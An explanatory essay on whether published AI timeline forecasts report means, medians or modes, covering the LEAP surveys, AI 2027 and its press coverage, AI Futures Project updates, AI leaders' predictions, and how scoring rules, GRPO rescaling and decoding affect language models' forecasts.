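*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the institute had reported these shares as probabilities. It also objected to the forced choice among three scenarios, because no option fits people who expect less progress than the slow scenario or something between two scenarios. A "best match" can also be a poor match, since panellists could choose "rapid" in 2030 because it came closest, even if AI had not produced a cure for cancer.

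The institute accepted that the figure needed the "best match" qualifier and rewrote the sentence. The report now says that the average expert expects that "23% of LEAP panelists will say the state of AI most closely mirrors" the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate, but it still doesn't give the experts' probability of rapid progress. One defender of the survey had called the original wording only slightly inaccurate, which would be fair if the panellists were sure to agree in 2030 about what had happened, as in the first row of the table.

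### The newest wave

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports LEAP's eighth wave, from April and May 2026. Here the institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that can beat a highly skilled professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A vote settles this question too, so participants gave the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year they expected this to happen if it did.

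The median expert gave an 80% chance that the vote would succeed. Assuming it did, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047. The institute's heading gives 2050 as the experts' median forecast for AGI, but that date applies only if the vote succeeds. A forecaster who held both of the experts' median views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050, which is half of 80%. The forecaster's overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057, when the chance assuming a successful vote reached 62.5%.

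The same wave shows how a mode can exaggerate a change. Participants forecast AI's importance in 2040 on Nate Silver's scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the average expected level rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the level they most often picked as most likely rose from 7 (picked by 38%) to 8 (picked by 43%).

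Experts again gave the most probability to level 8, a technology of the century, at 35% on average. They gave levels 9 and 10 another 35% combined, which a summary of only the most probable level would omit.

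## Which number do published AI timelines give?

Survey organisers choose which number their participants report, but forecasters who publish their own AI timelines choose for themselves and don't always make clear which number they chose. The scenario AI 2027, the best-known recent example, took its title from a date near the year its authors considered most likely. Newspapers later compared that year with a median, and so overstated how much the authors had changed their minds.

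### The year in the title

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story about how AI might develop. In it, AI systems automate coding at the leading AI company in early 2027 and then take over its research. By the end of that year, they far exceed the best humans at every cognitive task. In the ending that the authors thought more likely, AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

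Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 project, had a median of 2027 for AGI when drafting began in January 2024, according to the AI Futures Project. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median of 2031 when the scenario came out. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander explained that the team had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's "modal prediction" and because changing it would be annoying. Alexander and other members had later medians, and he suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". That implies about a one in five chance of events moving at least that fast, so 2027 was close to the team's 20% quantile.

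Readers of the launch post could learn quite precisely what kind of number 2027 was. The scenario itself explained this in its first footnote, and a supplement listed the medians in a table. Lifland later accepted that the team perhaps should have signalled the distinction more strongly, though he worried that heavy caveats would make the team less credible to readers who weren't used to them. In November 2025 the authors added a note near the top of the scenario, saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

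### An old mode and a new median

The AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model in December 2025, and several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast of doom. In January 2026 the group listed the errors in these articles. The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* all compared the group's old most likely year with an output of the new model. The *Post* also compared it with Kokotajlo's new median. Some articles implied that the group had once been confident about 2027. Several also attributed the default dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, but those dates came from Lifland's settings.

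The table shows how much the choice of number matters. Where a forecast gives only a year, the table uses the middle of that year, as the group does. Kokotajlo's newer mode comes from the curve that Ord discusses in *Broad Timelines*.

| Comparison for Kokotajlo | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode with mode | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Median with median | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
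| Old mode with new median | 2027 | December 2030 | 3.5 years |

The newspapers were right that Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later, but by mixing the mode and the median they exaggerated the change in his median by about 40%. The same mistake can make an unchanged forecast look delayed. In the lognormal example, the mode is 1.84 years and the median is 5, so a journalist who quoted the mode last week and the median today would report a delay of more than three years.

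The forecasters were partly responsible. They admitted that the comparison was "tricky" because they hadn't reported their new mode or their old medians very prominently. They changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings and wrote to the publications. Only one replied, and it denied any error in its article.

Voss (2026) repeated the mistake after it had been corrected, writing in October in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had revised his "median AGI timeline" from 2027 to 2034 in January. His median had actually moved from 2028 to December 2030, and by October he had already moved it earlier again.

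### The medians through 2026

The group's updates use three milestones, which are easy to confuse:

- An *Automated Coder* is an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- With a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
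- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what the group means by AGI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
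| April 2026 | TED-AI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The April figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which puts the change for TED-AI at about a year and a half. The forecast changed mainly because AI agents had improved at coding faster than the group expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead forecast slightly earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

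The largest change came on 10 November. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up this large by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Because that range includes 50%, the median for TED-AI could fall before or after the start of 2028.

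The January date for TED-AI and the November date for a Superhuman AI Researcher differ by more than three years, partly because they are for different milestones. A change in what the forecasts assume may also contribute. Before August, the group's supporting documents implied that its forecasts allowed for government action and other non-technical delays, but the members hadn't thought much about this, and some had assumed the opposite. Since August, all the forecasts have assumed that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, according to the AI Futures Project.

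Someone who wants to know when TED-AI will actually arrive must therefore also account for the chance that the group's assumption is wrong. Suppose she accepts a 50% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028 if the assumption holds, but thinks there is a 30% chance of a deliberate slowdown that would push it past that date. Her overall chance of arrival before 2028 is 35% (70% of 50%), so her median is later than the published one.

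The older entries in the group's record are even rougher. Kokotajlo's 2018 median of 2070 is a guess inferred from a forecast of 30% by 2040. A lognormal with a σ of 1 that also gives 30% by 2040 would have a median of about 2055. His November 2020 entry concerns a "point of no return", and his November 2023 entry concerns the automation of 99% of remote jobs.

Others read November's evidence differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. The two sides may be only a few percentage points apart on 2027, yet their medians fall in different years. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, whereas people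 with long timelines usually expect the delay to come afterwards, for example because AI developers will need data from fields outside AI. This is a good reason to move the date for TED-AI less than the date for an AI researcher.

### A model run once, or thousands of times

Besides the modal year and the median date, the group publishes the date its model gives when every parameter is set to its median value. The median date is the middle result of a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for each uncertain parameter, calculates an arrival date and repeats this thousands of times. The date with median parameters needs only one run of the model.

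The August update contains a small model that anyone can run by hand. It has three parameters, and these are Kokotajlo's medians:

- AI currently makes software engineers 2 times as fast.
- The speed-up minus one doubles every 5 months.
- An Automated Coder arrives when the speed-up reaches 20 times.

The speed-up minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. Together they take about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The calculation does not show how likely an earlier or later date is.

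If the doubling time were the only uncertain parameter, May 2028 would also be the model's median, because a longer doubling time always gives a later date and half the runs would fall on each side of May 2028. With several uncertain parameters, the median can be a different date. The difference can be small. For example, one of the simple methods in the November update gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty about the parameters. But the AI Futures Project warns that the difference is sometimes significant.

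A forecaster's own beliefs can differ from any of these outputs. In January, Lifland's forecast for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's, and his forecast for TED-AI was a year and a half earlier, because he thought the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. In August, Brendan Halstead found the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 too confident and lowered it to 60%. The group calls these adjusted figures "all-things-considered" forecasts, and the medians in the table above are of this kind. A newspaper that quotes the model's default output may therefore report a date that nobody in the group believes.

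### Four steps in a row

Running a model once with every input at its median can give a misleading result. Suppose a milestone needs four consecutive steps, and the time each takes is exponentially distributed with a mean of one year. An unfinished step then has the same chance of finishing each day, however long it has already taken.

The density for one step is e^(−t). It is highest at the very start, so the mode is zero. The median is ln 2, or 0.69 years. The total for all four steps has the density

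t³ · e^(−t) / 6,

which peaks at three years. The total can be close to zero only if all four steps are, and that is very unlikely.

| | Mode | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0 | 0.69 | 1 |
| One step's figure, times four | 0 | 2.77 | 4 |
| The real total | 3 | 3.67 | 4 |

As in Bernhardsson's three-task example, only the means add up correctly. Adding the four modes gives an immediate arrival. Adding the four medians gives 2.77 years, but the milestone has only a 30% chance of arriving by then.

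The size of the error depends on how the steps relate to each other. If one hidden cause makes all four steps equally fast or equally slow, the total is four times one step, and its median really is 2.77 years. If four teams work in parallel and the milestone needs all of them to finish, the median is 1.84 years, much later than the 0.69 years for a single team. If the four teams try alternative routes and any one is enough, the median is 0.17 years, and setting every team to its median gives a date that is too late instead of too early. Someone who sees a date labelled "median parameters" can't tell whether it is too early or too late without knowing how the model combines its parts.

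### Does a likely story run fast?

The four steps also illustrate a reader's criticism that scenario writers who keep asking "what is most likely to happen next?" will reach the end before the most likely end date, because steps can run late by far more than they can finish early. The authors did write AI 2027 one period at a time, then scrapped the draft and repeated the process.

The criticism is right about such stories in general, but it doesn't explain the year in this one, which came from a forecast about dates. The writers then fitted the events to that year. Lifland replied that by "mode" he meant only the most likely year for a superhuman coder to arrive, a milestone slightly stronger than the Automated Coder. He told AXRP that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, and that the team made few such changes.

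Choosing the most likely event at each point also removes rare events. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. The most likely story for any month leaves it out, but it has a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years. Leaving it out speeds the story up if the event is an invasion of Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, and slows it down if the event is a research breakthrough. Lifland pointed out that if a writer lists many possible breakthroughs separately, none may ever be the most likely next event, even though some breakthrough probably will come. The authors assumed that a few breakthroughs would happen and picked the ones they found most plausible.

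One defender compared the scenario to a project plan. A person may list steps that add up to four months of work but still expect the project to take six, because something unforeseen usually goes wrong. The list is more useful to a colleague who wants to criticise the plan, but six months is a better estimate of how long the project will take.

### Should a scenario use the most likely year?

Critics asked why a team whose median forecasts ranged from 2028 to the early 2030s hadn't set its story in 2029 or 2030. One critic called using the most likely year slightly disingenuous, and expected the public to dismiss people who warn about AI if the story's events didn't happen in 2027. Ord has a similar worry, because so many outlets reported the scenario as a precise prediction.

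Lifland answered that a most likely year is acceptable if it lies roughly between the 15% and 85% quantiles and the authors are open about it. He added that the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, because giving one person the final say seemed better than design by committee. The other authors found 2027 plausible enough to help with the scenario.

By Alexander's estimate of one in five, AI 2027 passed Lifland's test, but not every mode would. In a lognormal distribution, the chance of arrival by the mode depends only on σ. It is 16% in the running example, where σ is 1, and 7% when σ is 1.5. So the more uncertain a forecaster with this kind of curve is, the less suitable her most likely year is as a setting for a story.

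The mode can also be a poor guide to what a model has taken into account. One of the models behind the scenario used METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. In one version, the time horizon first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times then sum to

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 45 months,

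so the time horizon becomes infinite within four years wherever it starts. A Reddit user lowered the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which describes an AI that can do nothing at all. The forecast still peaked in mid-2026, while the median was 2035. A reader shown only the most likely year would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

Some supporters defended 2027 on the grounds that people deserve a warning about a grave danger that may come soon, even if it probably won't come that soon. This is a better defence than saying that 2027 is the most likely year. The hypothetical regulator for whom a year of being unprepared is four times as bad as a year of waiting does best to plan for the 20% quantile, and Alexander placed the scenario at about that point. 2027 was therefore a reasonable date to prepare for, given the authors' own beliefs. The critics' complaint is strongest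 against the title, because most people will remember only that, and they can't tell from it whether 2027 is a date to prepare for or the date by which AGI will probably have arrived.

No scoring rule applied to the AI 2027 forecasts. The scenario's authors offered prizes for good alternative scenarios, but nobody pays them for being right. They do grade their own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. The grade also depends on how the predictions are combined. Grouping them by category gives 58% to 66%, while treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

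The group also publishes whole probability curves, which a judge could in principle grade with the log score once a milestone arrives. But the forecasts are conditional on governments and companies not slowing AI down, so if either does, there is nothing to grade. The judge would also have to decide when a company "would rather" fire its researchers, a choice the company may never face.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

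Ord thinks that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones, and that choosing a better single number is the wrong goal. One reason is that well-informed people disagree about the date, so anyone with a narrow range has to assume that most of them see things less clearly than she does. Another is that the experts' own ranges are wide. Ord's forecast is for transformative AI, roughly an AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 10% and 90% quantiles are 3 and 100 years away.

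To show what a single number leaves out, Ord divides Kokotajlo's curve from early 2026 by US presidential terms. The curve puts 28% of the probability in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% in later ones. The next term is the most likely, but the most likely year, 2028, falls in the current one, so the mode again depends on how the years are grouped. Ord points out that a government that planned only for the next term would be unprepared in nearly two thirds of cases.

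Broad timelines can also change which projects are worthwhile. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time. A book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have, although an author who took "AI will arrive in four years" literally would not start writing one.

One reader accepted the wide distribution but not the advice. That reader gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, and argued that work aimed at early arrival has more influence because the dangers are greater and plans can stay closer to the present world. This argument is consistent with Ord's premise, since how much to prepare for each date depends on the stakes as well as the probability. It is another reason to publish the distribution, because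 planners can't work out from a median how much probability lies in the next two years.

Ord's probabilities predate METR's report, and a reader who finds that report convincing should move some of them earlier. His first argument still applies, since Mowshowitz and Tadepalli disagree with the AI Futures Project about the same evidence. A harder problem is explaining a distribution to people who don't think in probabilities. Another reader reported that most people found even "between 2030 and 2040" vague and unhelpful. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AI of this kind before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. That sentence gives an early quantile and a late one without naming either.

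### What AI leaders say

On 25 November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. He uses the term to mean, roughly, an AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can. His estimate is one point on his cumulative curve. It implies a median before 2028, but doesn't show his mode or how he would divide the other 35% among 2028, later years and never.

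With a judge and an agreed definition of Minimal AGI, Legg's 65% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.12 if Minimal AGI arrived before 2028 and 0.42 if it didn't. Nobody has promised to grade him this way, so he mainly risks his reputation. People who remember only that he "said before 2028" will grade him as right or wrong, and under that rule a 65% forecast scores the same as a 95% one.

Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, expects AGI within "two to three years", according to an October 2026 report in the *Free Press Journal*. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, so his date and Legg's aren't directly comparable. He also gave no probability, so, as with the "two-year timeline", listeners have to guess whether he means a mean, median or mode. If the middle of his range, 2.5 years, were the median of a lognormal with a σ of 1, AGI would have a 57%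 chance of arriving within three years. If it were the mode, the chance would be 21%. Even on the median reading, the chance of AGI arriving between two and three years from now would be only 16%. Without a probability, the statement can't be graded with a proper scoring rule, and its deadline moves back a year each time someone repeats it annually.

In January 2025, Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely" to come in 2026 or 2027. This describes a mode, with a two-year bin. A month later he called 2026 or 2027 possible for a similar milestone and thought it would "almost certainly" come no later than 2030, which is a high quantile. Together, these statements suggest a right-skewed distribution, though readers can't tell whether "almost certainly" means 90% or 99%. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting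 AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making predictions at all, then tries to define its term "powerful AI" precisely enough that events could prove the prediction true or false. The post also asks for intermediate predictions, which would let people check the forecast before the final date.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months. Their dates therefore behaved more like modes or early quantiles than like medians, though the leaders may simply have been somewhat overconfident. Leaders also have an incentive to name early dates,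 which can attract investors and staff long before anyone can check them.

Promising to grade forecasts in public gives a forecaster some reason to be accurate, if the forecasts are clear enough. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes a yearly *State of AI Report* with predictions for the next 12 months and grades them the following year. The Korean blog post *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"; Lee, 2026) reports that two of the previous year's ten predictions came true, five came partly true and three failed. Benaich's rule is that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them. The newest report, from October 2026, ends its list of nine predictions with the words "AGI 2027". Lee points out that the report doesn't define AGI. It also gives no probability, so Benaich will have to decide what he predicted after he knows what happened.

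## Which number do AI models report?

Whether an AI model's forecast is a mean, a median or a mode depends largely on how people train, use and rank the model. Developers choose the training reward, users or their software determine how one answer is drawn from the many the model could give, and benchmark organisers choose the formula that ranks models. These choices can conflict, so a model trained to give honest probabilities may still report something close to a mode when asked for a date.

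Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, write one *token* at a time (a word, part of a word or a digit). Before writing each token, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token. Together, these probabilities form a distribution over all the answers it might write. In the first stage of training, developers grade the model by the log score on the next token in a huge collection of text. Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, note that this rule is strictly proper, so an ideal model would reproduce the true distribution. But for dates of future events, that is a distribution over what people write, not over when the events happen. If most people who write down a date give the year they think most likely, an ideal model would produce a spread of their modes.

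### Rewards for right answers

Developers then train many models by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. For mathematics and factual questions, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the hit-or-miss score, so it favours the most likely answer. In the lognormal example, a model trained this way to name a year should always name the second year from now, which has a 12.6% chance, and expressing doubt would not increase its reward.

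Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, kept this reward but also had the model state its confidence, q, and subtracted a Brier penalty. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the best q is p, which gives an expected reward of p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model should give the most likely answer and its true chance of being right. In the example, it should say "the second year, 12.6%". The answer is still a mode, but the reader can now see how unlikely it is to be right.

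The log score can't replace the Brier score here, even though both are proper. With a log penalty, answering "the second year" with 12.6% confidence has an expected reward of −0.25. An answer certain to be wrong, such as a year in the past, earns 0 if the model gives it 0% confidence. The model would therefore earn more by giving a wrong answer on purpose, unless some answer had at least a 65% chance of being right. The Brier penalty avoids this because it can never exceed the one point earned for a right answer.

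Damani and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with 20,000 factual questions. They removed some or all of the passages needed to answer two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have to be unsure. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and how often the answers are right.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other tasks |
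|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong, with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

A model that gave every answer 100% confidence and was right 63% of the time would have a calibration error of 0.37. The Brier penalty almost removed the error on the training task but lowered accuracy by about one point. It worked less well on unfamiliar tasks, where the error was still 0.21.

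### Five proper rules with the same ideal answer

For yes-or-no forecasts, developers can reward the stated probability directly. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, under each of five proper scoring rules. They used 7,076 resolved questions about news events for training and another 965 for testing. One question was whether the March 2026 report would show US consumer prices up at least 4% from a year earlier. They gave the model only news from before the forecast date, and the questions resolved 7 to 90 days after that date.

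| Training reward | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.0434 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.0568 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.0538 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.0449 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.0954 |
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.1099 |

For comparison, always forecasting 28.5%, the overall frequency of "yes" in the test questions, would give a Brier score of 0.204. All five rewards improved on the original model. Most of the differences between them are small, but Beta(8,8) left the calibration error almost as high as before.

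Under mild conditions, every proper rule for a yes-or-no question adds up the losses of many hypothetical planners, each of whom takes a precaution if the reported probability is above her own threshold, t. A planner loses 1 − t if the event happens and she hasn't prepared, and t if she prepares and it doesn't happen. These rules differ only in how many planners they place at each threshold. The Brier score spreads the planners evenly, the log score puts more of them near 0% and 100%, and the spherical score puts more in the middle. Beta(2,8) concentrates them at low probabilities and Beta(8,8) around 50%.

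The only harm from a false report is the loss to the planners it misleads. The table gives the expected loss from two mistakes of ten percentage points. The scoring rules use different units, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Mistake | Brier | Log | Beta(8,8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying 15% when the true chance is 5% | 0.010 | 0.051 | 0.00005 |
| Saying 60% when the true chance is 50% | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.014 |

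With unlimited training, all five rules would lead to the same reports. But training here stopped after 200 steps, and each question had only one yes-or-no outcome. Beta(8,8) gives 15% and 5% almost the same score, so training with it does little to correct the model's small probabilities. This probably explains much of the model's poor calibration, because most of the questions resolved "no".

Turtel and colleagues trained the model only once under most of the rules, so luck may account for some of the differences. When they repeated the training three times for the log and Brier rewards, log training had the better average Brier score (0.1651, against 0.1662 for Brier training), reversing the order in the main table. The three Brier-trained models scored between 0.1635 and 0.1682, a range about nine times as large as the difference between log and Brier training in the main table. Average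 answer length also ranged from 363 tokens under the spherical reward to 2,692 under Beta(8,8), so the comparison doesn't hold computation fixed.

The models differed more consistently in the kind of error they made. Over the repeated runs, the log-trained models' answers varied less from one to the next, while the Brier-trained models were better at separating events that happened from events that didn't. This affects how a user should get a forecast from them. In the main runs, taking the median of five answers improved the Brier-trained model's score from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log-trained model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627.

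### How rescaling pushes probabilities to extremes

A developer can choose a proper scoring rule and then make the reward improper in the next step of the calculation. Many developers train models with GRPO, which compares the reward for each answer with the average for a group of answers to the same question. The standard version then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division causes the problem because the standard deviation depends on whether the event happened.

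Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model's reports cluster closely around r. Under the Brier score, a small change in the report changes the reward in proportion to 1 − r if the event happens and to r if it doesn't. The rewards in the group spread out in the same proportions. Dividing by the spread therefore multiplies the weight of "yes" outcomes by 1/(1 − r) and the weight of "no" outcomes by 1/r. If r is 70%, training no longer pulls the reports towards 70% but towards

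(0.7/0.3) / (0.7/0.3 + 0.3/0.7) = 84%.

Once the reports reach 84%, the same calculation gives 93%, and then 97%. Each round multiplies the odds of the current report by the odds of the event, so the reports move towards 100% if the event has a better than even chance, and towards 0% if it has a less than even chance. The log score gives the same figures because its two spreads have the same ratio.

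Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found this pattern in training in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They made up 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with a known probability of "yes", and let a toy model report anything from 1% to 99%. After training with standard GRPO, the model reported 1% for every category with a probability below one half and 99% for every category with a probability above it. The model's calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when they left out the division. They then trained a small language model to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. That model's calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

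Bereket and Leskovec trained only with the log score. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the log and Brier scores on real events, and the division made the probabilities worse with both. The paper also proved that when a question has more than two options, the division can flatten a forecast or move probability between options, though in the paper's runs the division made forecasts too extreme.

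Because of the rescaling, standard GRPO can produce a model that reports the mode of a yes-or-no outcome, 0% or 100%, even though the scoring rule rewards reporting the mean, which is the outcome's probability. Turtel and colleagues left out the rescaling for this reason.

Ye and colleagues also found that most of their model's improvement came from turning evidence into better probabilities, and less from finding better evidence. The model, GLM-4.5-Air, learned to search a news archive and give probabilities at several dates before each event. They collected the articles it found before and after training, then had several models forecast from each set. The articles found after training improved Brier scores by 0.011 to 0.016, on a scale where the worst possible score is 2. When both versions of GLM-4.5-Air read the same articles, the trained version scored about 0.06 better.

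Developers can also avoid the noise of single outcomes by rewarding agreement with a prediction market. When the reward depends on the outcome and a die comes up six, a model that gave six a 100% chance gets a better reward than one that correctly gave it one in six. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small models on 512 heavily traded prediction-market questions, with the current price as the right answer. As with reciprocal scoring, a model trained this way learns to report other people's estimate. Levy's best-known result, that a model with 1.5 billion parameters beat the much larger Claude Sonnet 3.5, is also based on closeness to the market price, not to what happened.

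### Drawing one answer from many

Suppose a model's possible answers about an arrival date follow the lognormal example. A user who takes the most likely year gets the mode, which falls in the second year from now. If the user instead asks many times, averaging the answers gives the mean, about 8.24 years, and taking the middle answer gives the median, about 5 years. *Decoding-based Regression* (2025) matches the mean, median and mode to their usual scoring rules. According to *TRACT* (2025), ordinary decoding, which turns a model's probabilities into text, implicitly uses the hit-or-miss score.

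Chatbots usually draw a single answer at random, weighted towards the more probable ones. Such a draw is a poor point forecast under either common scoring rule. In the example, its expected squared error is 234, twice that of the mean, and its expected absolute error is 8.6 years, compared with 5.6 for the median. Two people who ask the same model the same question may also get dates decades apart.

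Programs often use *greedy decoding*, which takes the most likely token at each step, to get a repeatable answer. The result may not be the mode, although many papers treat it as the mode. Suppose a model writes numbers one digit at a time, as Llama-2-7B does, and makes the example forecast on 1 January 2027. The most likely calendar year is 2028, at 12.6%. However, the 2030s have a 53% chance in total and the years 2027 to 2029 only 30%, so greedy decoding picks 3 as the third digit. The most likely last digit after that is 0, so the model answers 2030, which has a 10.7% chance.

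If the question instead asks in which year from now the milestone will arrive, the most likely first digit is 1, because 1 and every number from 10 to 19 begin with it. After writing that digit, the model is more likely to stop than to add any particular digit, so it answers "1", meaning 2027, which has only a 5.4% chance. The model gives each year the same probability under both wordings, but its two answers are three years apart, and neither is the mode.

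Averaging also has weaknesses. With 16 answers to the example question, the average would typically be off by 2.7 years through chance alone. *Decoding-based Regression* points out that a model also has a tiny probability of writing an absurdly large number. If one answer in a thousand is 5,000 years, the mean rises by five years.

Lukasik and colleagues compared these methods on tasks with known answers. In one of their illustrations, a model reads a product review and gives a 30% chance to one star, 30% to three stars and 40% to five. The mode is five stars, the median is three and the mean is 3.2. They drew 16 answers per question from PaLM-2, an older Google model, and compared the best summary for each error measure with greedy decoding:

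| Task and error measure | Model size | Greedy answer | Matching summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences, root mean squared error | Smallest | 1.078 | 1.028 (mean) |
| Similarity of two sentences, root mean squared error | Largest | 0.628 | 0.610 (mean) |
| Star ratings, average absolute error | Smallest | 0.495 | 0.474 (median) |
| Star ratings, average absolute error | Largest | 0.294 | 0.291 (median) |

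The matching summary always did better, but its advantage shrank as the models grew. It may not shrink in the same way for forecasts. A better model can become nearly certain how many stars a reviewer gave, and its mean, median and mode are then almost equal. But even a very good model can't be nearly certain when an uninvented technology will arrive, so the three can stay far apart.

### Models as graders

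Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, which offers a larger test of the same choice. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had four models grade pairs of answers and checked whether the models preferred the same answer as people did. The mean of a model's possible grades did better than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. The table gives the accuracy of two of the models when they graded each answer separately from 1 to 9, without first writing out their reasoning.

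| Summary of the grades | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 84.0% | 72.2% |
| Median | 84.6% | 73.6% |
| Mean, rounded to a whole grade | 85.2% | 75.0% |
| Mean | 88.0% | 79.3% |

Much of the mean's advantage comes from breaking ties. The mode gave both answers the same grade in 17% of GPT-4o's comparisons and 35% of Llama's, and a tie scores half a point. In those ties, the unrounded mean picked the preferred answer about 70% of the time. Rounding the mean removes more than half of its lead over the mode. This is a good reason to use fractional grades but only modest evidence that the mean is a better summary than the median.

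Wang and colleagues also found that writing out reasoning narrows the spread of grades. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation fell from about a tenth of the scale to about a twenty-fifth. The reasoning often determines the grade before the model writes it. Damani and colleagues found the same effect on factual questions, where the probability a model gave to the words of its final answer greatly overstated the chance that the answer was right. A user who wants the full spread of a date forecast therefore has to sample several forecasts, letting the model reason afresh each time, rather than rely on the probabilities of the final digits.

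### Reading the distribution inside the model

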